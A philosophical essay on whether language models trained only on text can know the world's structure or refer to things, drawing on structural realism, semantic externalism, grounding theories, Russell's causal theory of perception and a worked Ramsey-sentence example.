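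Frequencies in text can differ from frequencies in the world. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so writers rarely say so, while a dog with three legs is worth mentioning. Counting phrases would therefore greatly overestimate the proportion of three-legged dogs. But text also contains sentences like "dogs normally have four legs", and a model has to predict those as well, so the text as a whole may still convey the right proportion.

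Pietsch himself concludes that if developers choose the training text adequately, its structure represents corresponding relationships in the world. This condition is demanding because developers choose text for many reasons. They usually remove duplicates and passages with blacklisted words, and they may score a page's quality by its similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Ruyant takes this selection as evidence that models represent a class of texts their makers consider appropriate, rather than the world or natural language as such. On this view, when a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Like someone who uses a map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels, a user who takes the output as a statement about Venus is misusing the model.

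One of Ruyant's reasons is that many tokens are fragments, such as the "und" in "undesired", and a fragment of a word does not stand for a part of a thing. This is unconvincing because the letters in "cat" do not stand for parts of a cat, yet the word refers to cats. Ruyant also argues that a model trained on texts should count as a model of texts, just as one trained on data about molecules counts as a model of molecules. But data about molecules are also records, and we don't usually conclude that a model trained on them is a model of records. Ruyant's strongest reason is that developers design and describe these systems as models of language. This is relevant to how people ought to use a model, but it does not establish what a system trained this way could know.

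### Inference without a guaranteed link to facts

A different argument starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains the meaning of a sentence by what people may infer the sentence from and what they may infer from it. Most theories instead explain meaning by how the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. Inferentialism is a form of anti-representationalism, the view that language does not work by mirroring facts.

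Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism fits language models well. People infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" without adding the premise that all apples are fruit. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, treats such inferences as basic and formal logic as coming later. Models seem to learn in the same order, since they pick up ordinary inferences from the way people use words and nobody programs in the rules of logic.

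On this reading, a model can master the practice of inference without any guaranteed relation to the facts. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would then probably output the false sentence, although no apple had changed. People could distort later training in the same way by rating false answers highly. Arai and Tsugawa describe this condition with the philosopher John McDowell's phrase "frictionless spinning in a void". They conclude that truth for a model can only be agreement between the model and the people who converse with it, and that a model's output is best understood as not describing the structure of the world at all.

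The example about apples shows that the link between a model and the facts can be broken, but so can links that give us knowledge. Tampering can make a thermometer unreliable, but an intact one still measures the temperature. The appeal to agreement has a worse problem, because it implies that the answer about rainbow-coloured apples would become correct if enough people rated it highly. We could not then say that the altered text had misled the model.

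Inferentialism is also hard to use as a basis for contrasting models with people. If language in general does not mirror facts, then human language doesn't either, and models lack nothing that human speakers have. Brandom's own version does connect language to the world, because it counts seeing something red as a proper circumstance for calling it red. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a text-only model fits a more extreme version, which leaves out perception and which Brandom rejects. They also acknowledge that their reading conflicts with Brandom's view that the world has a conceptual structure of its own.

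### Knowing the task and knowing the world

The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul (2023) allow for more of a connection. In *From task structures to world models*, they distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. A model gains it by working out from the input what the task is and predicting accordingly. For example, "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") usually comes before a summary, so a model that has learned this will write a summary after it. Worldly knowledge requires using a world model, a representation that preserves the structure of real things and processes, such as how objects move when pushed.

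A system could have a great deal of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. For example, a model might translate well by learning which words and phrases in one language correspond to those in another, without using any knowledge of the physical world.

Yildirim and Paul also asked GPT-4 two questions, ten times each. The first was whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and the model correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered wrongly eight times. The physical situation is the same, so a system that relied on a model of how objects balance should have done equally well on both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

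In Pietsch's terms, changing "ball" to "sphere" should have made no difference, and GPT-4 had not learned this. More varied text might teach a model to ignore the change, so a correct answer would not prove that it had worldly knowledge. Whether a system has worldly knowledge depends on what it uses to reach its answers.

Yildirim and Paul think that text-trained models can have worldly knowledge as well as instrumental knowledge. A network is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress it. One way to do this is to recover the processes that produced the text, including the events that people were describing. Detailed world models take a lot of computation to run, however, so Yildirim and Paul expect a model to acquire only as much worldly knowledge as the common tasks in its training require. It might predict which way spilled water will run but not its exact path. Worldly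 knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, and a model could have some about one subject and none about another.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that no amount of such structure would be enough. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem of how symbols that a system handles by formal rules can come to be connected with things in the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models circumvent this problem rather than solve it, because the models work with text whose writers had already connected their words with things.

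The argument for this view compares two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them, and also has direct experience of the world. A model turns the question into tokens and computes further tokens, which a person then interprets. The model never experiences what the words describe. The regularities it detects are therefore second-order, meaning that they are patterns in how people describe the patterns they have found. For example, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that Paris is the capital of France.

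Some proponents of this view explain the difference between speakers and models with an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski. The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The words about snow are in quotation marks in the first half of that statement but not in the second. On this account, competent speakers can go from the quoted sentence to the fact about snow, while a model only rearranges quotations.

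Floridi and colleagues take the same approach to defining hallucination. A model's answer is sound if a well-informed person could draw every claim in it from reliable texts on the matter. Any other answer is a hallucination, even if it is true. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answered a question about programming. The answer counts as a failure because the company's documents did not support it. An answer that repeats an error from the reliable texts, however, is sound. This definition is reasonable for judging a tool, but it already assumes that a model's claims should be checked against what people have written rather than against the facts.

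The most important part of Floridi and colleagues' argument is their concession that patterns in text mirror the world's structure, because people write systematically about a shared world, and that a model can use this. They deny that this amounts to grounding, on the principle that "inheritance is not possession". That principle does not seem enough to rule out structural knowledge. Someone who learns the layout of the Paris Metro from a map has inherited the mapmaker's work but still knows the layout. If a model lacks such knowledge, the reason can't simply be that other people collected the information. It would have to be that the model cannot take the information to be about Paris, and whether it can depends on whether words can pass on their connection to things.

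### Whether prediction sets a limit

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply to the idea that a system that only predicts tokens, or only learns statistics, cannot know about the world. Like Millière and Buckner, they hold that a system's training goal does not determine what it can do. They see predicting tokens as a way of learning a language.

They support this by comparing training with a method for checking whether a sentence belongs to a language. In a language whose only sentences are "dogs bark" and "cats sleep", the method checks "dogs bark" by finding everything that can come before "bark", which is just "dogs". Removing "dogs" then leaves only the empty string, so the sentence belongs to the language. The same check on "cats bark" fails because "cats" cannot come before "bark". Training uses the same materials, with "dogs" as the input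 and "bark" as the target.

The comparison explains how a model can learn which strings are acceptable, which a sceptic would grant. For the more important part of their reply, Gomes and Shyam draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that any knowledge can be evidence for further knowledge, whether or not it came directly from the senses. Johannes Kepler inferred the shape of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Isaac Newton inferred the law of gravity from Kepler's results without needing to repeat the observations. People also remember that lead melts at about 327.5 °C long after they have forgotten how they learned it.

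A model's training text contains a vast amount of such knowledge, and people wrote much of it because it was true. Gomes and Shyam argue that this gives a reliable causal connection between the facts and the states of the model, and that reliability is enough for knowledge. This is a good answer to Arai and Tsugawa, who show only that the connection is not guaranteed. Gomes and Shyam also ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from our access to viruses or quarks, which we know only through instruments and much theory. Given enough time and varied messages, the octopus might come to know about life on the islands. Like Chalmers, they make an exception for skills such as riding a bicycle.

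They claim only that prediction and statistical learning set no limit in principle on cognition or semantic grounding. They make this plausible, but they do not show that a system can get from text to the world. Newton already understood that Kepler's results were about planets, but a sceptic can say that the octopus has excellent evidence about messages and that nothing has yet made it evidence about coconuts. The comparison with quarks also assumes that the octopus has something equivalent to a physicist's instrument readings.

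### The same structure, a different subject

In structural realist terms, the text-only view accepts that models have structural knowledge but holds that this knowledge is about text. The relata are tokens, and the relations are ones like "often follows" and "appears in similar contexts". The model has direct access to these, so the text is not an unobservable world whose nature is hidden from it. On this view, the model lacks knowledge of the world that the text describes, including its structure.

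If text is treated as what is observable, a structural realist would credit a model with knowing a Ramsey sentence, which says that there are some things and relations, whatever they may be, that lead people to write as they do. The text-only view drops this claim about what exists and keeps only the regularities in the writing, much as an instrumentalist treats physics as a tool for predicting what instruments will show.

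In its stronger form, the view is that text and the world have different structures, so a model that has learned the structure of text has not learned the structure of the world. The examples of three-legged dogs and the altered sentences about apples support this for particular cases, but it is hard to believe in general. Even Floridi and colleagues accept that text mirrors much of the world's structure. In its weaker form, the view is that the two structures may match, but the model's knowledge is still only about text.

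The weaker form cannot rest on abstract structure alone. If a pattern among city names in a body of text is isomorphic to the pattern among the cities themselves, the pattern alone does not determine whether a model that has learned it knows about the names or the cities. Settling that requires something else, such as where the model's data came from or, as Williams proposes, which correspondence explains its success. The same is true of the claim that the model knows the structure of the world.

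## The view that language connects models to things

Even if the pattern in a set of city names cannot determine whether a model knows about the names or the cities, the history of the names might. "Lyon" appears in the training text because people have used that name for centuries to talk about Lyon. Some philosophers conclude that a model's words already refer to particular things. On their view, "without relata" does not describe language models, and the comparison with structural realism understates what the models can know.

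### How words reach things

The argument relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a person's words refer to depends partly on facts outside her mind, such as where she got a word and what earlier speakers used it for. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against the assumption, held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs.

Kripke described a chain of use in which parents name a baby, people who know the child use the name, and others pick it up from them. Long afterwards, a reader who knows almost nothing about the person can use the name to refer to him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) gives the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. If Luke repeats the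 sentence, he says something false about Peano. If beliefs fixed reference, he would instead have said something true about Gödel, because his one substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel.

Putnam made a similar point about substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". Before either planet had chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about the liquid they drank. But our word referred to H2O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids each population had been talking about.

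The example of elms and beeches also comes from Putnam. Someone who relies on experts to tell them apart is still wrong if he points at an elm and says "This is a beech". He could not be wrong if his word "beech" covered both kinds of tree.

### From Luke to a language model

Suppose that a model trains on the sentence that Luke read and later outputs it. Mandelkern and Linzen compare this with a case, adapted from Putnam, in which ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that spells out the same sentence. The ants have said nothing about Peano, because they don't belong to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. Luke does, so he has said something about Peano even though he has never met him and could not distinguish him from Gödel.

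A language model gets names from the same linguistic community as people do. Bender and Koller argued that a model receives only form, and that form does not determine meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms a model receives have histories, and that these histories fix what the words refer to, whether or not the model has access to them.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text messages. If Izzy learned to chat normally and wrote something about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is a person, and when he writes "Get me out of here!", he wants to get out. Whether a model has anything like wants or intentions is part of the dispute.

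Kripke thought that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so breaks the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether models can have such intentions, and they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

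Without intentions, the history of a word may be too coarse to fix its reference. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that wherever people have encountered water, they have also encountered oxygen, since water contains it. The history of the word "water" can therefore explain why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Appealing to experts does not obviously help, because even chemists use "water" for slightly different substances in different experiments.

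This is a problem for any theory that relies on history alone, but it concerns how "water" first came to refer to water, which people settled long before language models existed. A model only has to inherit that reference. According to Kripke, though, inheriting a word's reference takes an intention too, and this is a harder problem for models. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not need them, but doubts that either is true.

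Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that intentions matter in nearly every sentence. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal, when it is a cricket bat. What she said seems false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat, so her intention must determine what she said. They argue that a model has no such intentions, and that it encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind is meant. The second claim holds only for the first step of processing. In later layers the model's state for "bat" depends on the surrounding words, so passages about caves and cricket will produce different states. These states are still not intentions, but they distinguish the two senses as an intention would.

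They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text could end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept the case and reject the conclusion, because Twin Earth shows that two speakers can be internally alike and refer to different things.

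Internalists deny that words are attached to things. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, hold that a word is a kind of instruction to the speaker's own mind, and that referring is something people do with words rather than a property of the words themselves. Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of the same marks, but they differ because we suppose that somebody meant something by the message.

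Baggio and Murphy also argue that externalism suits only a narrow class of expressions, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what the history of the use of "democracy" would lead back to, or what place "here" refers to when a model writes it. This limits the externalist argument, but the argument still applies to "Lyon" and "lemon", and one such word is enough to connect a model to a particular thing. They also object that models process tokens, and that a token such as "lessness", from "motionlessness", is not the sort of thing that has a history of use. But names in telegrams still refer, even though a telegraph sends them one letter at a time.

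Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with denying reference altogether. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes it, a model's biography of Peano contains no false statements about him, however many mistakes readers find in it. One solution they consider is to count the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of our linguistic community.

### From words to internal states

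Even if a model's words refer to things, it doesn't follow that the model knows anything about those things. The words in a book also refer to things, although the book doesn't know anything. One has to consider a model's internal states to credit the model itself with a connection to things.

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, describes three ways in which a system's states or words can have meaning, each of which comes in degrees. Functional grounding comes from a role within a system, as a chess bishop is defined by how it moves. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding comes from contact with things. Lyre thinks that text-trained models have a good deal of functional grounding, a little social grounding, and indirect causal grounding. On this view, they have causal grounding because people in contact with the world wrote the text,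 and models trained on it develop internal representations with a structure similar to the world's.

Lyre illustrates this with Papageno, who grew up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. Papageno's grounding is indirect, like a model's. It would become gradually more direct if he were given pictures, then direct perception, and finally a body that can act.

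A structural realist can agree with most of this. The evidence that Lyre offers for world models is structural similarity, which is what we would expect if models knew only structure. Any further connection to things has to come from the causal chain through human writers. But being caused by something is not enough for knowing about it, since a footprint is caused by a foot and knows nothing about it.

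Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to say what else is needed. Their question is whether a model's states can be about things in the world independently of how users interpret its output. Linking a word to other words does not help, because it only connects one representation to others, and neither does linking it to an image. What they call referential grounding connects a representation to a thing. They set two conditions for it:

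1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training has selected the state because it carries that information, which gives the state the function of carrying it.

This notion of function comes from biology. The function of hearts is to pump blood, since hearts exist today only because earlier hearts pumped blood. Functions also make mistakes possible. A state whose function is to track fire is mistaken if it occurs when there is no fire. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it, because tracking fire is not its function.

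The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. The second is harder, because the immediate goal of training is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's rankings of answers adds another goal. Suppose people rank accurate answers higher, and an internal state helps the model correctly answer questions about water's boiling point. Training will then tend to preserve that state because it carries information about water, and whether the state succeeds at its task will depend on how water behaves. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can have the same effect in limited domains, such as a board game in which the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board.

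On their account, whether a network's states represent anything depends on the network's history. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model, it would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing. No user could tell the two networks apart, so this result may seem absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept it because, without a history of selection, nothing would make some of the network's outputs successes and others failures.

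They do not claim that models know or understand anything. In a 2026 post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, since training may favour tracking features of the world that people don't single out. When a model writes "lemon", the word could refer to lemons while the state that produced it tracked something slightly different. We would then learn little about what the model itself represents from an argument about the history of words.

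### Whether these theories only add descriptions

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, issue dated 2023, published 2026) objects that no theory of this kind can connect representations to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière had dismissed other kinds of grounding because they connect representations only to other representations. Cojocariu replies that their own two conditions are also a description, connected to other descriptions in the philosophical literature. Cojocariu holds that language "can only produce concepts about grounding", and that grounding itself is an organism's encounter with the world, such as a cat tracking a mouse. On this view, a child already has grounding with dogs before she learns the word "dog".

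This objection fails as a general argument. A theory of reference describes a link, and whether the link exists does not depend on the theory. A chemist's account of combustion is made of words, but wood still burns in the way it describes. If the objection worked, it would also rule out every account of how people refer to things, including Cojocariu's. Cojocariu tries to avoid this by introducing a notation meant to point to experience without describing it, but then describes what the notation points to as individual, built up through encounters and present in animals.

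Cojocariu has two better objections that do not rely on that argument. The first is about selection. A frog whose eyes failed to detect flies went hungry, so flies themselves had a part in selecting the frog's detector. Training rewards a model when a person approves of its text. If most raters believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would favour saying so. The states that training selected in the model might then have the function of tracking what raters believe rather than what is true.

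This is a gap in the argument from human ratings, and careful checking by raters reduces it but does not remove it. A similar gap exists for frogs, since a frog will snap at a small pellet as well as a fly, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether its detector's function is to track flies or small dark moving things. Anyone who thinks the frog represents flies despite this problem needs a further reason to deny that a model can represent water.

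The other objection is that the frog's detector responds to a fly that is there now, while a model's states come only from other people's past encounters with things. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon learn that "outside" means a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. It will not change until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

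The Mars example shows that a text-trained system depends on people to tell it when the world has changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard this complete dependence on people as a substantial difference from animals. But the example does not show that the model's words fail to refer. The suggestion is dangerous because it is about going outside. Nobody's use of Peano's name has responded to him since he died in 1932, yet we still refer to him. Cojocariu is right that a map drawn from other maps "preserves the geography without visiting the terrain", but such a map still represents that terrain.

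### Referring, picking out and knowing the nature

Even if externalists are right that models can refer to things, doing so is a small achievement. Referring to a thing is different from being able to pick it out or knowing its nature, and people often manage one of the three without the others, as the table shows.

| Achievement | Someone who lacks it | A text-trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to a thing | A person who has never heard of beeches | Its words refer, if externalism applies to models |
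| Picking it out | A person who talks about beeches but cannot tell them from elms | It can do so from a written description, but not by looking |
| Knowing its nature | A person in 1700 who could recognise water but did not know its composition | It depends on what "nature" means |

A text-trained model can describe the smooth grey bark of a beech and the lopsided base of an elm leaf, which many people who use the words "beech" and "elm" cannot do. But it would need someone to describe real trees to it before it could identify them.

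In discussions of Twin Earth, the nature of water is its chemical composition. A text-trained system can learn this from the sentence "water is H2O" as easily as a schoolchild can. Structural realists usually mean something deeper by "nature", and they would count most of the hidden nature Putnam had in mind as structure. The formula gives the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule, and science describes those atoms in turn by their parts and behavior.

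A structural realist can therefore accept that a model refers to things and still deny that it knows their natures. Structural realists already say this about people and electrons, and Chalmers's thinker/talkers are in a similar position. Mandelkern and Linzen's own argument depends on this difference between referring to a thing and knowing its nature. They can say that a model refers to Peano only because reference requires so little, and for the same reason we can learn little about what the model knows from the fact that it refers.

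Both sides can use Twin Earth to support their view. Suppose that engineers train one model on all of Earth's text from before chemistry and another on Twin Earth's, which is identical word for word. With the same training procedure and starting weights, the two models will have the same internal structure. If externalists are right, "water" refers to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, so a model's internal structure alone does not determine what its words refer to. But nothing in either model would show which liquid its word referred to. The difference in reference gives neither model any knowledge of the liquid's nature, and people on the two planets before chemistry would have lacked that knowledge too.

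The remaining disagreement is about what to call knowledge. On the strict reading of structural realism, a system that has read that lemons are sourer than oranges does not know what "sourer" means. But if its words inherit their reference, the sentence it learned is about lemons, oranges and sourness. A sceptic can reply that the system has a true sentence that only other people understand, like someone who repeats a physicist's remark that quarks carry colour charge. An externalist can answer that people learn most of what they know about distant things from sentences like that.

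How much such a learner knows seems to depend on what she can do with the sentence, which a chain of use does not explain. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models may inherit reference but argues that a historical link to Paris does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee's explanation is that people use the two names in different patterns, which training turns into numerical relations inside the model. If that is right, a word's history helps determine which city the model's claims are about, but the model needs structure to reason about either one. A structural realist may want people to have such a link to things too, since causal relations are one possible reply to Newman's objection.

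## What counts as observation for a text-trained system

Grover Maxwell's Ramsey sentence about radium is informative because "clicks" keeps its ordinary meaning. Anyone who has heard a Geiger counter knows what the two unnamed properties are supposed to cause. A text-trained system has never heard one, but it has the string "the counter clicked" and a vast number of others. If it knows the structure of anything besides text, it must have inferred that structure from strings. Russell worked out how such an inference could go when it starts from perception, so his account is the natural one to try on text.

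### Russell's argument from perception

Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, described what happens when we see the sun. Light leaves the sun, crosses space and sets off changes in the eye, the optic nerve and the brain. The last event in this chain is a percept, and it is the only one we know directly. We have to infer the rest, and Russell relied on two principles to do so:

1. Different percepts have different causes. If someone hears two notes at once, two different stimuli have reached her ear.
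2. Relations among percepts mirror relations among their causes, in that they have the same logical and mathematical properties. If notes form a series from low to high, their causes also form a series in some respect.

Neither principle lets us infer anything about the qualities of the causes. Russell wrote that in physics we must not use "the blueness of blue", though we may use blue's difference from red or yellow.

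Frigg and Votsis set out the argument in four premises. All knowledge rests on perceptions. We know both the structure and the qualities of our perceptions. We have no good reason to think that the qualities of our perceptions reveal the qualities of their causes. But the two principles give us good reason to think that the structure of our perceptions matches the structure of their causes. It follows that we can know only the structure of the external world.

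The fourth premise depends mainly on the mirroring principle, which is hard to justify. Votsis, in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, searched Russell's book for an argument for it and found none that works. The first principle does not imply mirroring, since causes could differ whenever percepts do and still stand in quite different relations from those among the percepts. Votsis defends mirroring on the grounds that we could hardly know anything about the external world without it. *Reconstructing the upward path to structural realism* calls for stronger support, in the form of experimental evidence that links the structure of perceptions to the structure of stimuli.

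Maxwell already preferred to talk about observation sentences instead of percepts, and Votsis argues that this change loses nothing that matters for knowledge. But a text-trained system has only the sentence "the needle points to 7", while the person who wrote it has also seen the needle and understands the sentence.

Text preserves the structure of speech much as Russell's argument requires. Russell pointed out that a book in phonetic spelling has the same structure as the sounds of someone reading it aloud, just as a gramophone record has the structure of the music. It is harder to get from the speech to what the speaker was talking about. Russell observed that in "Cæsar loves Brutus", the word for the relation is as much a physical thing as the two names are. A relation between two men therefore appears on the page as an order among three words. A writer can also reverse the names without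 changing the fact, as in "Brutus is loved by Cæsar". The sentence is connected with Cæsar's feelings only by the habits of English speakers, not by physical laws like those that connect a sound with its recording.

### Paraphrase, fiction, error and silence

"Lyon is south of Paris" and "Paris is north of Lyon" are different strings that report the same fact. If the positions of the cities cause both strings, the first principle fails, because one cause has produced two different effects. If the writers' typing is the cause, the principle holds, because typing different letters takes different movements, but then we can infer only something about typing. Russell could move fairly freely between the light just outside the eye and the object it came from because they are closely connected. With text, the nearest cause is somebody's choice of words, and it is doubtful that we can infer the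 positions of the cities from that choice.

The first principle was also meant for one perceiver at a time. Votsis points out that two people may have different percepts of the same thing without violating it. They can still agree on a name because each reacts consistently and they can attend to the thing together. A body of text combines the habits of millions of writers, some of whom write "lorry" and some "truck". A system can correct for much of this by grouping strings that can replace one another without affecting what comes next, as Pietsch's account of training would lead us to expect. It could then apply the first principle to the groups. But passages that use the name "Mark Twain" differ a good deal from those that use "Samuel Clemens", so the system would treat them as two men until it read that "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name.

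Fiction is a problem for mirroring. It resembles a mirage, in which the appearances have a common source but we are mistaken about where it is. The sentences about Sherlock Holmes have a common source in Arthur Conan Doyle, not in a detective. Fiction is less like a dream. Russell thought that even someone who believed in nothing outside his own mind could tell his dreams from waking life, unless the dreams were unusually rational and coherent. Good fiction usually is coherent, and the Holmes stories also fit much of the geography of Victorian London. A system can learn from encyclopedias and reviews that Conan Doyle invented Holmes, but it then has to give some strings more weight than others, and neither of Russell's principles specifies which.

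People correct errors of perception by using another sense. A stick half in water looks bent, but we can feel that it is straight. A text-trained system can only compare strings with other strings. Many of them describe Napoleon as short, although he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time. Other strings correct the error by explaining that his recorded height of five feet two was in French feet, which were longer than English ones. Counting strings would not have been enough to find this correction, because writers copy one another and a thousand repetitions may come from a single mistake.

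The last difficulty is what writers leave out. Russell never claimed that different causes always produce different percepts. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning, and a glass of water that gives someone typhoid may look just like one that doesn't. Text leaves out far more than perception does. For example, hardly anyone has written that a cup stayed on the table after they put it there.

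Writers also do not leave things out at random. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared Russell's inference to discovering a pattern on a large white screen. Chemical treatment of a few small patches brings out pieces of red curves that fit into a set of concentric circles. Inferring the rest of the circles would be reasonable if the patches were a random sample. Writers, however, choose which facts to report, and they tend to choose surprising ones. A system may be able to allow for this, as with the four-legged dogs, but it has to learn how writers select facts by using text that already reflects their selection.

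### Too little or too much

In *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, Psillos (2001) calls arguments like Russell's an "upward path" because they start from what an empiricist would accept and are meant to lead to realism. In *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, Votsis (2005) presents Psillos's objection as a dilemma about the first principle.

Suppose someone hears three notes. By the first principle, there are at least three different stimuli, but there may be a fourth too high for her to hear. The world may therefore have structure that her percepts lack, and Psillos concludes that she cannot infer the world's structure from theirs. If she adds the converse principle, that different causes always produce different percepts, then there are exactly three stimuli, one for each note. But a realist should allow that the world may differ in structure from how it appears, and the converse principle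 rules this out in advance.

Votsis replies to the first half of the objection that Psillos omits the mirroring principle. The first principle only matches each percept with a separate cause. Mirroring adds that the causes stand in corresponding relations, so the percepts as a whole match a part of the world. The listener knows that the causes of her three notes form a series, whatever else may be vibrating. This knowledge is incomplete, but it is still knowledge of structure. In reply to the second half, Votsis argues that an exact match is only the ideal. Everyone accepts that the senses sometimes malfunction, and Russell claimed only a "roughly one-one relation". When the two discussed this at a conference, Psillos conceded that his objection fails if an exact match is the ideal limit of knowledge, but he was not sure Russell had seen it that way.

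The second half of the dilemma has little force for text, since nobody would assume that every difference between two facts appears somewhere in writing. The first half is more serious for text than it was for perception. Votsis's reply works if the text has less structure than the world, as a list of true sentences about capital cities does. But fiction and error put patterns into text that match nothing in its supposed subject matter, so text as a whole does not match even a part of the world. A system would have to separate the reliable strings from the others before Votsis's reply could apply.

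The tolerance for imperfect matches also matters more for text-trained systems. Frigg and Votsis accept some mismatch between perception and the world, but admit that it is hard to say how much is too much. This vagueness is not a serious problem for perception, because an animal whose perceptions of tigers varied at random would not survive for long. Similarly, a community whose members shouted "tiger" at random would get no use from the word. This is a reason to expect a fair match between text and the world on subjects where people act on what they read and notice when it is wrong, such as railway timetables and the boiling points of liquids. The reason is weaker on subjects where writers face no consequences for mistakes.

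### The Ramsey sentence of three strings

It is easier to see what a text-trained system could infer from a very small body of text. Suppose the text consists of three strings:

- s₁: "Navy is darker than sky blue."
- s₂: "Sky blue is darker than cream."
- s₃: "Navy is darker than cream."

Someone who understands and believes this text has a small theory about it, according to which each string reports a fact and the three facts hold. Let D be the relation "darker than", let n, k and c be navy, sky blue and cream, and let R(s, D, a, b) mean that string s reports that a stands in relation D to b. The theory is then:

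R(s₁, D, n, k) & R(s₂, D, k, c) & R(s₃, D, n, c) & D(n, k) & D(k, c) & D(n, c)

The strings are the only things the system observes, so its Ramsey sentence has to replace the terms for the colours and for "darker than". If it keeps R, the result is:

∃Z∃x∃y∃w [R(s₁, Z, x, y) & R(s₂, Z, y, w) & R(s₃, Z, x, w) & Z(x, y) & Z(y, w) & Z(x, w)]

In words, there are three things and a relation such that s₁ reports that the relation holds from the first thing to the second, the relation does hold, and likewise for the other two strings. This is almost as specific as the original theory. Because s₁ is a sentence of English, it reports that navy is darker than sky blue, so only the original colours and relation make the Ramsey sentence true.

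If the system does not know what reporting is, R has to be replaced as well:

∃Q∃Z∃x∃y∃w [Q(s₁, Z, x, y) & Q(s₂, Z, y, w) & Q(s₃, Z, x, w) & Z(x, y) & Z(y, w) & Z(x, w)]

The words themselves are now enough to make the sentence true. Let the three things be the expressions "navy", "sky blue" and "cream", and let Z be the relation of coming before another expression in one of the three strings. "Navy" comes before "sky blue" in s₁, "sky blue" before "cream" in s₂, and "navy" before "cream" in s₃. Q can be the relation between a string and two expressions that it contains in that order. A sceptic who thinks that the system knows only about text could accept the sentence without changing her mind. Requiring the three things not to be words would hardly help, because three books at different prices could then make the sentence true instead. Newman's objection relies on this kind of result.

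The answer therefore depends on whether the system may keep R. Frigg and Votsis call relations of this kind mixed because they connect something observable with something unobservable. They think replacing mixed relations is in the spirit of structural realism, since one of the things related is unobservable. They also describe an alternative from the philosopher Pierre Cruse, who would keep any relation or property that we can observe in at least some cases. For example, we can see that some crystals are octahedral, so we may also describe a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride as octahedral.

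By Cruse's test, people may keep the reporting relation. A child who sees a dog and hears her father say "There's a dog" observes both the report and what it is about. A text-trained system also has some cases like this, because people write about text. "The word 'cream' has five letters" is a string about a string. A summary may appear beside the article it summarises, and a review may quote the poem it discusses. A system might learn from these what reporting is, and then extend the idea to strings about things other than text, such as lemons.

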